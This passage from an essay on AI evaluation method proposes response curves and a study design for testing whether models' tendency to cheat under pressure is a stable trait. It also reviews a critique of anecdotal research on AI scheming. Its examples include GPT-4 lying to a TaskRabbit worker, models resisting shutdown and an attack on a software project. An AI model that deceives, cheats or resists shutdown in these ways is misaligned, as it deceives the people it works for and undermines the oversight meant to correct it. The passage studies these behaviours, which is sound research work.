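Mischel and Shoda defined children's situations by features that recur in many places, such as whether an encounter is friendly and whether it is with an adult. Earlier researchers had defined situations by place or activity, such as woodworking or the dining hall, but even a stable pattern across these would be little help in predicting how a child behaves anywhere else. For models, the equivalent of Mischel and Shoda's features is something like "the honest route is blocked", which can occur in almost any task, rather than a label like "expense claim".

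The engineer can measure how far a pattern depends on wording by correlating the patterns from two sets of prompts that word the same incentives differently. Suppose a model reacts unusually strongly to some kinds of incentive, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds when averaged over all wordings. Suppose each wording adds further variation with a standard deviation of 1. The two patterns would then correlate at about 0.2 with one wording per incentive in each set, and at about 0.56 with five. If the differences came entirely from the wording, the expected correlation would be zero however many wordings the engineer used.

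A defender of the trait could also explain away any evidence against it. Mischel holds that situations are equivalent only if they mean the same thing to the person, so if Model A ignored a deadline, the defender could say that the deadline must have meant something different to Model A. That may be true, but the engineer has to check it independently, by asking the model about the incentive in separate runs before looking at the cheating rates.

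A curve is a stronger claim than a list of "if… then…" statements, because it requires that the levels have an order and that two numbers describe the rates at all of them. Data can therefore contradict it more easily.

### Anecdotes about scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes. "Scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Most papers on scheming report how often a model misbehaved, but their discussion often focuses on a few striking examples. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs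 would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange, and that trainers had been unintentionally prompting Nim to sign.

One AI example from Summerfield and colleagues is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind. They point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

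They also criticise studies that compare a model's rate of misbehaviour only with zero. Models make mistakes and their outputs vary at random, so a rate above zero doesn't show a hidden motive. One study of models playing chess against a strong program defined a "hack" to include unexpected moves, which could just be bad moves.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting how often and in what circumstances a behaviour occurs, using control conditions, and testing whether the result holds across models and scenarios. A response curve follows much of this advice by design. Each point is a rate with a known number of runs, and the zero-pressure level is a control. The researcher also has to predict a direction, which the data can contradict. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Summerfield and colleagues' critique as an influence on their methods, and their study is a good example of following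 those recommendations.

A curve doesn't answer every part of the critique. If the engineer picks a scenario because Model A behaved dramatically in it, running it thousands of times at six levels still produces a result about only that scenario. A curve also can't show that the behaviour deserves a word like "scheming". Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing a sinister story with a harmless one that has the same structure. For example, a model might have instructions to recommend one dessert but information that another is better. If its recommendations shift along the same curve as its resistance to shutdown, the simplest explanation for both is that it handles conflicting instructions inconsistently.

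One confirmed attack on a real software project, like the one by Mythos 5, is still reason enough to tighten controls before anyone has estimated a rate. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst-case risks, and that testing every control condition may take too long when models change every few months. But they compare a single case to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only the pattern over many points can distinguish the two.

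### A minimal design

The study below is roughly the smallest that could justify treating the slope as a trait. Its numbers follow from the earlier estimates of variation, so an engineer with better estimates should change them.

| Part of the design | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | Fewer could easily fall into the same order by chance |
| Pressure levels | 4 (0, 3, 6 and 9) | Two give a slope, and the others show whether the line bends or reverses |
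| Settings | 2 (coding and purchasing) | The engineer uses coding to predict purchasing |
| Scenarios | 20 per setting | Slopes probably vary a lot between scenarios |
| Wordings | 3 per scenario at each level | Keeps one odd phrase from passing for a pressure effect |
| Repeats | 5 per wording | Separates scatter from chance |

That makes 1,200 runs per model in each setting and 19,200 in all, about 3% of the number in *Propensity Inference*. Writing 40 unrelated scenarios would probably be the hardest part.

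Suppose a model's slope varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.30, and each wording shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of a model's slope in one setting would be about 0.076, and the difference of 0.35 between Models A and B would be more than three times its standard error. Doubling the repeats would lower the standard error for one model to only 0.073, while doubling the scenarios would lower it to 0.054 for the same number of runs. Any spare money should therefore go into new scenarios rather than more repeats.

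A pilot can show whether the full study is worth running. It needs only levels 0 and 9 with ten scenarios, which comes to 300 runs per model. If every model stays near 0%, or they all shift by about the same amount in log-odds, the engineer can stop and report one rate per model along with the common shift. If the shifts differ, the main study should use fresh scenarios, because the pilot scenarios may have exaggerated the differences.

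In the main study, the engineer fits the curves on the coding scenarios. A different person writes the purchasing scenarios and keeps them private. The engineer then measures each model's rate at level 0 in purchasing and uses it to make two predictions for the higher levels. One adds the model's own slope from coding, and the other adds the group's average slope. Both can include the same correction if the purchasing levels are stronger or weaker than the coding levels.

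For Models A and B, these predictions would be very different. Suppose the level 0 rates in purchasing are 2% and 8%, as in coding, and no correction is necessary. With each model's own slope, the predicted cheating rates at level 9 are about 65% for Model A and 25% for Model B. With the average slope of 0.325, they are 28% and 62%.

The engineer should write down in advance what would count against the trait. The clearest evidence would be that, across the eight models, the average slope predicts the purchasing rates as well as the models' own slopes do. A second check is whether the models' slopes fall in the same order in both settings. Even if slopes were perfectly stable, and their true values had a standard deviation of 0.15, measurement error would lower the correlation between settings to about 0.8. With eight models, the rank correlation would exceed 0.64 about one time in twenty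 if the slopes in the two settings were unrelated, but it would fall short of 0.64 about one time in four even if they were perfectly stable. A low correlation alone is therefore weak evidence against the trait, but it is much stronger if the models' own slopes also predict no better than the average.

The engineer should also split the prompt wordings for the coding setting in half and estimate each model's slope separately from each half. If Model A's slope in one half predicts its slope in the other half no better than Model B's slope does, the slopes reflect the prompts rather than the models. The engineer then has no reason to expect the slopes to hold in the purchasing setting and can skip testing it.
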